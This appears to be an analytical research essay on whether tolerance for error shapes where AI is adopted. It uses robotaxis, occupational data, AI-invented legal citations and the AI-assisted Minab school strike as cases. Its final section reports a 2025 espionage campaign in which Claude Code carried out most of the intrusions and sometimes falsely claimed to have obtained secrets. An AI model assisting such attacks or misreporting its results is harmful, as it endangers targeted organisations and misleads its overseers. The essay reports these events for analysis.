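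Part of this stricter standard is reasonable, because a software fault spreads as widely on the road as it does in medicine. NHTSA's investigation covers about 3,067 cars that use the same system, so if the system misjudges children near schools, every car does. Koopman worries that an update could turn the fleet into a "death machine" overnight. Nothing equivalent can happen to human drivers, and a good record before the update would not prevent it.

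Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the average driver is also a low standard. The average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. A sober, careful driver could be less safe in a car that is only slightly better than average. The gap IIHS found is large enough that this is a much weaker reason to refuse a Waymo than to refuse a car that barely beats the average.

Other reasons have less to do with risk. Liu says about 95% of driverless cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations people find routine, so a machine's errors look stupid even when they are rare. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with driverless cars, and a company profits from the cars. People know how to punish a bad driver, but blame for software is spread over a whole organisation.

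Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That depends on the public tolerating the crashes in the meantime, and what happened to Uber's and Cruise's programmes suggests it might not. A developer that expects one bad crash to close the company has good reason to make its cars much safer than the average human driver, whatever the law requires.

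Zipper raises a different problem: pleasant, easy rides could lead to more driving and so to more crashes. At an 82% lower crash rate, driverless cars would have to cover more than five times the miles they replace before injuries rose. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for deaths.

### Streets before freeways

The strongest sign that low tolerance for error shaped the automation of driving is that Waymo's driverless cars came to city streets before freeways, even though freeways are in many ways easier to drive, with no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Tesla's early Autopilot, which had an owner ready to take over, was mainly for freeways. Waymo, with nobody at the wheel, opened on city streets in 2020 and was still testing its freeway driving in October 2025. It then halted freeway trips for more than two months in 2026. A mistake at 65 miles per hour is much harder to survive,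 and stopping in the lane is itself dangerous.

Demand also favored this order because taxi customers are mostly in cities, so the order doesn't prove that companies cared most about avoiding errors that can't be undone. But it is hard to explain by skill alone, and it is what a company with that priority would do.

Driving fits the pattern that tasks are automated later when their errors are dangerous, although it first seemed to be a counterexample. Before Waymo could remove the driver, it had to build a service that relied on slow streets, maps, remote helpers and frequent stops, which took about a decade longer than producing a demonstration. Its cars drive 17 million miles a month, roughly one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

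## Does tolerance for error predict AI use across the economy?

A few extreme cases can be chosen to fit almost any theory, so hundreds of ordinary occupations are a fairer test than driving, software and mathematics. Most researchers who study AI across the economy start from the Occupational Information Network, a US Labor Department database that divides about 900 occupations into some 18,000 tasks, such as preparing a tax return or authorising a drug refill. They score each task on some trait and compare the scores with data on jobs or AI use. Their results suggest that what AI can do predicts fairly well where people use it. There is little evidence that error tolerance improves the prediction, mainly because nobody seems to have measured it separately.

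### The 2017 criteria

In *Science* in December 2017, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell first formally stated the idea that tolerance for error helps make a task suitable for machine learning (introduced in MIT IDE's *What Can Machine Learning Do?*, 2017). A summary from Brock University lists their eight criteria for suitable tasks, including that the task gives the system feedback on a clear goal and that it tolerates errors and doesn't need a provably correct answer. Tolerance for error matters because these systems work with probabilities, so even the best of them make mistakes (Wladawsky-Berger, 2018).

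Some of the list is out of date. It included long chains of reasoning as a sign that a task suits AI poorly, but AI now proves famous theorems. It also included the need for a provably correct answer, which turned out to help in mathematics because proof checkers can verify the AI's work. A list of task traits easily misses this, since the checker is part of the setting and may not exist when somebody writes the list.

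### The 2018 scores

In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) wrote a longer version of the list, with 23 statements about what makes work suitable for machine learning. Online workers rated how well each statement fitted 2,069 work activities on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team applied the ratings to 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations.

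The scores implied that machine learning would affect most occupations but take over few of them entirely. That has held up well so far, but the ranking of occupations has not. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9, just ahead of morticians, and massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compared the scores with what people asked Claude and ChatGPT to do in 2025 and found very little correspondence. Data warehouse specialists and business intelligence analysts top the paper's own ranking, which is based on usage.

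This failure is weak evidence about error tolerance. Steele and Cruz note that the 2018 rubric gave high-stakes tasks lower scores, but it weighted all 23 statements equally. Moving one statement from the lowest rating to the highest changes a task's score by only 0.17, about half the standard deviation between tasks. Even a strong effect of error tolerance could therefore be masked by the other 22 traits.

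The technology also changed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; updated November 2026) scored occupations separately for each generation of AI. It compared the scores with the share of workers in 141 occupations who say they use generative AI in their jobs, which averages 45%. The correlation is −0.01 for the machine learning that came before chatbots, so knowing which jobs suited the old technology doesn't help predict where workers use generative AI.

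AI use across occupations has a correlation of 0.73 with a widely used measure by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks a language model could speed up. That measure accounts for slightly more than half of the variation between occupations, which leaves the rest for error tolerance, licensing, habit and survey noise. It may already include some error tolerance, because it is based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality, and a task that needs slow checking might not pass.

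### Producing work and judging it

In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) divides work into producing an output and judging whether it is right. If AI makes drafts easy to produce but people still have to judge them, jobs that consist mostly of producing should shrink first. Gan had a language model score 19,265 task statements from 0 (pure judging) to 100 (pure producing).

Four people then scored a random 200 of the statements without seeing the model's answers. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four. The people disagreed by 24 points on average, and the model predicted the average of any three of them better than the fourth person did. The scores are therefore about as good as scores of this kind can be, but the distinction between producing and judging is unclear.

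Gan found that white-collar occupations with a higher share of producing grew more slowly in every period since 2012. An occupation whose share was ten points higher typically grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly between 2022 and 2025. The gap was also 1.4 points between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT, so AI is not the obvious cause. The test could have missed a modest change in the gap, though, because it could reliably detect only shifts of at least about 0.9 points a year.

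Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad job families, such as management and office support. When Gan compared occupations within the same family, the effect over 2019 to 2025 shrank by about four-fifths. A long decline in clerical work could produce much of the pattern without AI. The Labor Department's existing ratings of how much a job involves inspecting, monitoring and judging explain about 6% of the differences in growth on top of other factors, compared with about 1% for Gan's scores.

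Gan also scored AI's ability on the same tasks. If AI is causing the pattern, a large share of producing should hurt an occupation most where AI is most capable. Some of the results fit this prediction, but the overall effect is not statistically significant.

Judging tasks can also tolerate error. Proofreading does, because a reader can check a spelling correction in a second and undo it just as fast. Gan's scheme counts proofreading as judging, which should protect it, but *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) ranks proofreaders second among 894 occupations for how feasible it is to train AI on their tasks.

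Dominski and colleagues found that occupations whose exposure to AI rose most between 2023 and 2026 didn't lose jobs overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such fall. Most of the decline came from clerical and customer service work, and little came from programming, where AI improved most. The team doesn't claim that AI caused the decline.

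This order doesn't necessarily contradict the tolerance hypothesis, because employment is a poor measure of automation. The hypothesis predicts that coding would be automated before customer service, since code is easier to check than an answer to a customer. But companies may want much more software when it becomes cheap to write, whereas customers don't ask many more questions when answers become cheap.

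### The price of near-perfect accuracy

The break-even formulas treat the AI's success rate as fixed, but a firm can often pay for a better one. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* adds this cost for computer vision (AI that interprets images). The team surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurately each of 420 vision tasks needs to be done. It also ran experiments on how accuracy improves with more data, longer training and larger models. Each extra unit of these helped less than the one before, so the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first.

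To estimate how much work an imperfect AI saves, the team used *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a worker sorts photos of damaged parcels into four equally common categories. Before looking, the worker faces 2 bits of uncertainty about each photo. If an AI suggests the right category 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly across the other three, about 0.63 bits remain after its suggestion. If sorting time is proportional to uncertainty, the AI saves 69% of the worker's time.

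The table uses invented prices for this example. The worker's time on the task is worth $10,000 a year, an 80% accurate model costs $100, and each halving of the error rate multiplies the model's cost by ten.

| AI's accuracy | Time saved | Cost of the model | First-year gain for one firm | First-year gain per firm if 10,000 share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | $100 | $4,700 | $4,800 |
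| 90% | 69% | $1,000 | $5,900 | $6,900 |
| 95% | 82% | $10,000 | −$1,800 | $8,200 |
| 99% | 95% | $2.1 million | −$2.1 million | $9,300 |

A firm acting on its own does best to automate partially, stopping at 90% accuracy and keeping the worker for the rest of the job. If the task tolerated one error in ten, the firm could let the AI work alone at that accuracy. But if the task required 99% accuracy, replacing the worker would mean spending $2.1 million to save less than $3,000 more a year. Low tolerance for error therefore favours keeping a person involved even when an accurate enough AI is technically possible.

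The paper estimates that about 11% of vision tasks, measured by pay, are worth automating within single firms, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one supplier sells the same system to the whole economy, as the last column of the table shows. General-purpose AI models are already supplied this way, with one company training a model that millions use, so 11% is probably too low an estimate for AI as a whole.

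However, the estimate of time saved may be too high. In the parcel example, the worker has to check every photo unless the AI can flag the doubtful ones, and AI agents have been poor at telling their successes from their failures. The experts' accuracy requirements were an input to the team's calculation of which tasks firms should automate, but that calculation doesn't show whether firms actually automate those tasks.

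### Feasible tasks where people don't use AI

Anthropic's measure of *observed exposure* compares what language models could do with what people use Claude for. A task counts in full if Claude does it automatically at work and counts half if Claude assists a person. By the Eloundou measure, AI could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, while Claude covered 33%. Coverage was highest for computer programmers (75%), followed by customer service representatives, and was 67% for data entry clerks. About 30% of workers had jobs with no coverage.

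Of the tasks that Anthropic observed, 97% were ones that the Eloundou measure rates as feasible, so people rarely use AI for tasks beyond its rated capability. But many feasible tasks did not appear in Anthropic's data. For instance, the measure gives its top score to authorising drug refills, which Anthropic had not seen Claude do. Utah's experience with AI prescribing suggests that licensing and the harm a wrong refill can do are two reasons. Anthropic lists legal limits, special software requirements and the need for human verification among the possible causes of the gap, but it hasn't measured how much each contributes.

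Error tolerance can't explain the whole gap, because the gap is wide even in computing, where errors are unusually easy to catch. Part of the gap comes from measurement, since Anthropic has data only on its own customers, counts rarely observed tasks as having no AI use, and uses data from 2025.

How people use Claude fits the hypothesis a little better. Steele and Cruz found that the tasks where assistance most outweighed automation were mainly teaching, counselling and scholarly writing, where no quick test shows whether the work is good. But some of this may be an artefact of how Anthropic sorts conversations, since a student who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis can be counted as a teacher getting assistance.

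Differences in AI use between countries point to causes other than error tolerance. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that, among workers in 35 European countries, similar exposure to AI leads to more use in some countries than in others. Beyond how digital workplaces are, the best predictors are how widely employers provide training and how much abstract work jobs involve. A spreadsheet mistake probably does about as much harm in one European country as in another, so error tolerance is unlikely to explain much of the difference. With only 35 countries, the correlations are rough.

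People say they hold AI to a higher standard at work than in private life. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, asked 170 people in 2024 how important it was that their AI tools were accurate. For work, 24% called it extremely important, compared with 9% for private life. People who relied heavily on AI at work were less likely to be stricter about accuracy there than in private life. This may be because people with error-tolerant jobs rely on AI more, or because people who rely on it stop worrying about its mistakes. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

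### What people hand over to agents

Chatting is a forgiving way to use AI because the user reads every answer. Setting up an agent to do a job repeatedly shows more trust. *Who Delegates to AI?* looks for evidence of this trust in about 888,000 "skill" files published on GitHub, each of which describes a job for an agent and gives it instructions. The paper ranks 748 occupations by how closely these descriptions match the Labor Department's statements of each occupation's tasks. Programmers and software testers ranked highest, followed by management analysts, and oral surgeons ranked last.

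The ranking correlates at 0.56 with the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, which scores how feasible it is to train AI on each job's tasks, and at 0.47 with a version of the Eloundou measure. Its correlation with Claude use is only 0.26. The researchers' explanation is that people build an agent only where the technology works reliably, whereas trying a chatbot costs almost nothing. The arithmetic of error tolerance predicts the same for unattended work. However, at least half of the occupations score zero or close to it on the Claude measure, so any ranking based on it is crude.

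The study also tests whether AI goes first where wages are highest. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid ones have more matching agents. Among those that require a master's degree or more, the pattern reverses, even after the researchers account for what current tools can do. They suggest that expert work is harder to specify in advance, or that professionals have more freedom to resist writing it down. Licensing and more serious consequences for mistakes would produce the same reversal, but the study measures neither.

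These results come mostly from technically skilled people who like to share their work, though the pattern also appears in a separate marketplace of skills for the AI agent Manus. A published file shows that somebody built an agent for a job, but not how often the agent runs or whether anyone checks its output.

### The missing test

Researchers could test this directly by scoring each task separately on how hard its output is to check, how easily errors can be fixed and how valuable a success is. They could then see whether these scores predict AI use among tasks that AI does equally well.

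Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, came closest to answering this question. They had a language model score tasks on 35 traits, including the consequences of errors, and compared the scores with Claude use. The strongest correlation, only 0.17, was with generating ideas, which tolerates errors well because a person can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion. Tasks with predictable outcomes should be easier to check, but Claude was used slightly less for them, perhaps because ordinary software already does many of them.

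Their method makes a real effect of error tolerance hard to see. They averaged the consequences of errors with traits such as time pressure and number of steps into a single complexity score, and complex tasks had more AI use. Their data also cover only about 3,500 tasks that people already bring to Claude, which leaves out most tasks that people avoid giving it because mistakes are dangerous. And they didn't hold AI's capability fixed.

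Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink score verification and feedback separately for 17,951 tasks, and have published the scores. Their index measures whether a developer could train AI on a task, so it leaves out the harm an error would do. They haven't yet tested it against adoption. Its most interesting predictions are about people who monitor and control machinery, such as air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink see a "clear automation risk" in this work because it has clear outcomes and immediate feedback, and developers can simulate it. If error tolerance determines the order of automation, AI will take over payroll, which also scores high on their index, long before it runs a reactor. If the two were automated at about the same time, how easily AI can learn a task would look like the better predictor.

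The relevant traits tend to occur together, which makes a proper test harder. In the same index, a single common factor accounts for 69% of the variation across eight traits, so tasks that are easy to check are usually also easy to simulate and score. To separate their effects, researchers would need pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect. The work of financial examiners and programmers is one possible pair. In Gan's data, AI can handle a similar share of each, but examiners mostly judge while programmers mostly produce.

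Another obstacle is that "stakes" and "ease of checking" are vague criteria for a language model to score. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a more concrete measure, the time it takes to find out whether an output is right. This is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, and it could be years for a bad investment plan. The paper counts the whole period in which an error stays hidden as part of the cost of verification, because somebody is liable for the error throughout. Researchers could estimate that period in hours for thousands of tasks.

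Besanson and Todeschini call for studies that link people's tolerance for error on particular tasks to records of their AI use. AI companies hold those records, but they group the conversations by task in the data they publish, so one entry can cover code for a prototype and code for a pacemaker.

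## Why is AI used where its errors cannot be undone or go unchecked?

Hundreds of lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that an AI invented, without looking up the cases, which anyone can do in a minute or two. The US military used AI to help plan more than 1,000 strikes in a day, though nobody can undo a strike. At first sight, error tolerance doesn't explain either use. The lawyers skipped a quick check, and the people who gained from the speed of the strikes were not the ones who died when the targeting was wrong.

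### Invented cases in court filings

A language model asked for precedents sometimes invents a case, complete with name, court and date. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

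Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But the database covers only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, and nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed.

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in mid-October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

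*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that compare citations with real court records, so the cost of checking can't explain the lawyers' mistakes. Legal research tolerates a lot of AI error as long as somebody uses such a tool, and lawyers have adopted AI as early as the hypothesis predicts. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work this year, up from 80% a year earlier. But the hypothesis wrongly assumes that people will make a check because it is cheap.

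### Why people stop checking

An invented citation looks like a real one, so readers see nothing on the page that would make them look it up. Checking also seems less necessary when the tool comes from a trusted supplier. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. In one appeal this year, a lawyer admitted using such a tool, and the court warned that the risk remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor the product.

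More reliable AI can make people less likely to check it. If an AI invents a case in one brief out of three, a lawyer who checks will learn not to trust it within days. If it does so in one brief out of 300, a lawyer who checks 100 briefs a year has a 72% chance of finding nothing all year. Checking then feels like a waste of time, though an invented case in a filing still does as much harm.

Knowing about the risk isn't enough either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist, he only removed the quotation marks, and the brief still misdescribed the decisions. Those decisions were real, so a tool that checks only whether a case exists would have missed the errors. As invented cases become rarer, misdescriptions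 of real ones will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and somebody has to read the decision to catch them.

These examples show how checking fails, but not how often it fails or which reason matters most. An experiment could settle that by planting errors in AI drafts and counting the lawyers who find them.

### Targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

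The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab was one of the first day's targets. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it at more than 170 people.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest press account, a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. US databases still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the neighbouring base by about 2017, and it had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

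Planners entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records, though it isn't clear why. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and US Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on those teams reviewed the site before the launch.

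If comparing old and new images of a site and searching for it online takes two hours, checking 1,000 sites would take ten people about five weeks, or one person about a year. Software that lists targets faster doesn't shorten this work unless somebody designs it to.

### What remains unestablished

Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources also blamed people. Reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared recent satellite photos with older ones.

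According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the targeting platform contained alerts. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which some users were relying on Maven for such warnings. If CNN's sources are right, better alerts alone wouldn't have saved the school.

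The role of Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently was not decisive in choosing targets.

Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That would make the AI's role assistance by definition, but a person who has seconds or minutes for each target can't do much to correct the AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by November 26, and the US government has not accepted responsibility. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that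 the strike was a war crime, because the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

Planners without AI might also have struck the school, since they would have been misled by the same database entry. In 1988, without any AI, the overwhelmed crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause such deaths, and that AI that copies current practice can speed up this type of error.

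The military had reasons to value speed above accuracy. An opening attack does the most damage before the enemy can hide, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, praised AI for letting leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times. The software has probably improved since then, but the military was evidently willing to use it when it was less accurate than people.

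The gain may have been smaller than commanders expected. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, while Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that leaders mistook the speed and scale of strikes for victory.

### When someone else bears the cost

A company can break even with a less reliable AI when other people bear some of the losses from its errors. Suppose a car park uses AI to read number plates and issue fines. A correct fine earns the company $50. A wrong one costs it $5 to cancel and costs the driver $200 in time and distress. Ignoring the small cost of each reading, the company profits if the AI is right more than about 9% of the time. If the company also had to bear the driver's loss, the AI would need to be right more than about 80% of the time.

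Invented citations work in much the same way. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that they waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, according to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. They may also harm the judges whose names appear on decisions they never wrote. Suppose checking a brief takes $300 of a lawyer's time and there is a 5% chance that it cites an invented case. In the US cases where lawyers had to pay, the median amount was $3,000, so even a lawyer who was certain to be caught would save only $150 on average by checking. If an invented case wastes $10,000 of other people's time, the check would save them $500. (The lawyer's $150 leaves out lost clients and the risk of suspension, which for many lawyers matter more than the money.)

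In Minab, almost all the loss fell on Iranian families, who can't vote the US government out and have little hope of suing it. The deployer therefore tolerated far more error than the people under the missiles would have.

Deployers can also be less tolerant of errors than the people at risk, as robotaxi companies are, because one notorious crash can put them out of business. Whether the deployer is more or less tolerant, the order of automation depends on the deployer's losses. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but also easier to abuse, because any reckless use of AI fits it if one assumes afterwards that the deployer didn't mind the errors. A fair test has to estimate the deployer's losses, such as fines, refunds and lost customers, before looking at where AI is in use.

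### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build a model around two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and on how long errors take to show. Comparing them gives four zones of work (the examples here are not the paper's).

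| Zone | Automating | Verifying | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Code with thorough tests |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | Advice on a 30-year investment |
| Human artisan | Hard | Affordable | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Mentoring a troubled teenager |

People first used AI mostly for chat, images and short pieces of code, which the paper attributes to how quickly they could verify the output. As AI takes on longer jobs, more work moves into the runaway risk zone, where a firm can profit by skipping verification.

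Suppose a firm sells AI-written valuations of small businesses. Checking one costs $200. Of those left unchecked, 2% contain a mistake that does $20,000 of harm, and the firm would pay $2,500 of that. Each check prevents $400 of harm on average, so it is worth its cost to society. But it saves the firm only $50 on average, so the firm gains $150 by skipping it. A competitor that skips checks can also charge less, which puts pressure on careful firms to do the same.

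According to the paper, verification will become scarcer for two further reasons. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their jobs leaves fewer experts later. Senior experts also record their knowledge in data that can train their replacements. Gan models the loss of junior practice too, and points out that the shortage of experts would appear only when the missing juniors would have become senior. Nobody has yet tested that prediction.

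The argument is theoretical. The four zones follow from assumptions about the two costs, and the paper doesn't measure how much of the economy lies in each zone. The legal cases also expose a gap in the scheme, because easy verification makes a task safe only if someone has a reason to do it. Generating a citation and confirming that the case exists both take little effort, which puts the task in the safe industrial zone, yet lawyers still filed invented cases.

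The zones also depend on legal liability. If the valuation firm had to pay for all $20,000 of harm, it would check every report. Firms can also sometimes check only a sample, which costs less and still shows how often the AI is wrong. But sampling is little help with rare disasters, because a sample will usually miss the one target in a thousand that is a school.

### How much output gets checked?

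Gan's model includes a formula for the share of output that somebody or something checks. Let m be the share that automatic checks can handle, G the number of outputs, k the hours a person needs to check one, and H the hours that reviewers have available. Then, up to a maximum of 100%,

share checked = m + (1 − m) × H / (kG).

If automatic checks cover 20% of the output and people can check half of the rest, 60% of the output gets checked. If AI doubles the volume and the number of reviewers stays the same, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the share checked falls to 40%. Another doubling reduces it to 30%. Keeping the share at 60% through the first doubling would require twice as many reviewers, or automatic checks that cover 47% of the output while people still check a quarter of the rest. If automatic checks can cover everything, the share checked stays the same as volume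 grows.

Cutting the number of reviewers has the same effect on the share of output checked as adding output. An organisation that checks 60% of its output and then loses nine in ten reviewers, as Central Command's civilian-harm team did, would check only 24%, even if output stayed the same.

The formula doesn't account for how many errors the unchecked outputs contain. Checking 40% could catch most errors if reviewers could pick out the riskiest outputs, but that is difficult because agents have a poor record of telling their successes from their failures. Checks can also become shallower without becoming fewer. Gan found that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021 even as submissions grew. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. The formula still counts every ICLR paper as checked,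 just as it counts every software change that an engineer skims.

### Can AI do the checking?

The strongest objection to Catalini, Hui and Wu is that machines can do some of the verifying. AI has already made mathematics easier to check by translating proofs into code for proof checkers, so human time doesn't always limit verification. In Gan's formula, better automatic checks raise m, which can offset a large increase in volume.

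After the Minab strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven that let it reassess intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. If software could catch them after the strike, skipping these checks beforehand was partly a choice and not a limit of the technology.

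Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that an AI checker, like an AI code reviewer, shares blind spots with the AI it checks. How serious this is depends on the evidence the checker uses. A second AI that read the same outdated database would also have approved the school as a target, but even a fairly weak one with recent satellite images and a web search might have caught the error. The military has added more public information to its targeting process, but Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an error it flags can remain there until a person fixes it.

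### Making deployers pay

Liability makes the deployer pay for harm to others, which moves its break-even rate towards the one that counts everybody's losses. If the car park had to compensate each wrongly fined driver with $200, its AI would need to be right more than 80% of the time. If only one driver in ten claimed, that requirement would fall to 33%. Many victims never claim, because they don't know that an AI made the decision, can't prove that it was wrong or can't afford a lawyer. A company too small to pay a large claim also has little reason to worry about one.

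Insurers can charge more to firms that don't check their AI's work, so those firms pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects companies to sell AI work with a guarantee against errors, and expects the ability to price these guarantees to be a major source of profit. Some insurers have already slowed automation by refusing to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and none exists for new uses or very rare disasters.

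Professional sanctions have a longer record. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 mention a professional sanction and 158 mention a payment, the largest being $110,204. Some courts now make lawyers pay for the harm to others. One New York judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

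Sanctions have not stopped the problem. Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn notes that it persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Courts tend to reduce penalties for lawyers who admit the mistake quickly, which encourages admitting errors more than checking for them. Penalties may also miss the people who set the workload. In the case Brinsa describes, the court made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

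Charlotin's database shows a fall this year, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, not sanctions. Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database now has 944 cases from earlier years, already about a third more than it held at the end of December.

The number of cases involving invented citations can't show whether lawyers check more, because it also depends on how many of them use AI and how often the AI invents citations. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help. Better models should reduce invented citations in both groups, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so if sanctions work, the number of cases should fall faster among lawyers.

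The military faces no comparable penalty, but it changed Maven after Minab. Public outrage can evidently change a deployer's behaviour without a court or an insurer, though in this case it did so after the children had died. The reported changes concern software, data and procedures, not the size of the civilian-harm teams. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

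## Do AI's dangers appear first where failure is cheap for the attacker?

Criminals and spies intend the harm they do to others, so they care only about failures that hurt them. If AI's dangers appear in the order that tolerance for error predicts, attacks that can be retried with little loss should come much earlier than attacks that have to work the first time.

### Why unreliable AI should help attackers first

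*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* argues that in computer security, AI's dangers appear first where failed attempts do the attacker little harm. An attacker can ask a model for twenty drafts of a fraudulent message and send only the best. The attacker also learns quickly which attempts work, because an account either opens or it doesn't. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, AI doesn't need to match a human hacker to be useful, as long as it excels at speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

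A 1% error rate would hardly matter to an attacker, but it could overwhelm a defender, who has to act on what the AI reports. Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, and ten of them are part of an attack. A monitoring AI that misjudges 1% of events would probably catch at least nine of the ten, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours a day. For one analyst to check them all in a working day, the AI could misjudge only about one in 10,000 harmless events.

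An AI that responds to attacks by itself must be even more reliable, since a false alarm could cut off a machine that the business needs. Intruders can also try to manipulate an AI inside a company's defences.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

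Claude sometimes made mistakes that would be unacceptable in most jobs, such as inventing login details or claiming to have obtained secret information that was actually public. An invented password wastes little of an attacker's time because it fails as soon as anyone tries it, but a false report of a secret wastes more because a person has to recognise that the information is public. Anthropic still considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they didn't stop this campaign.

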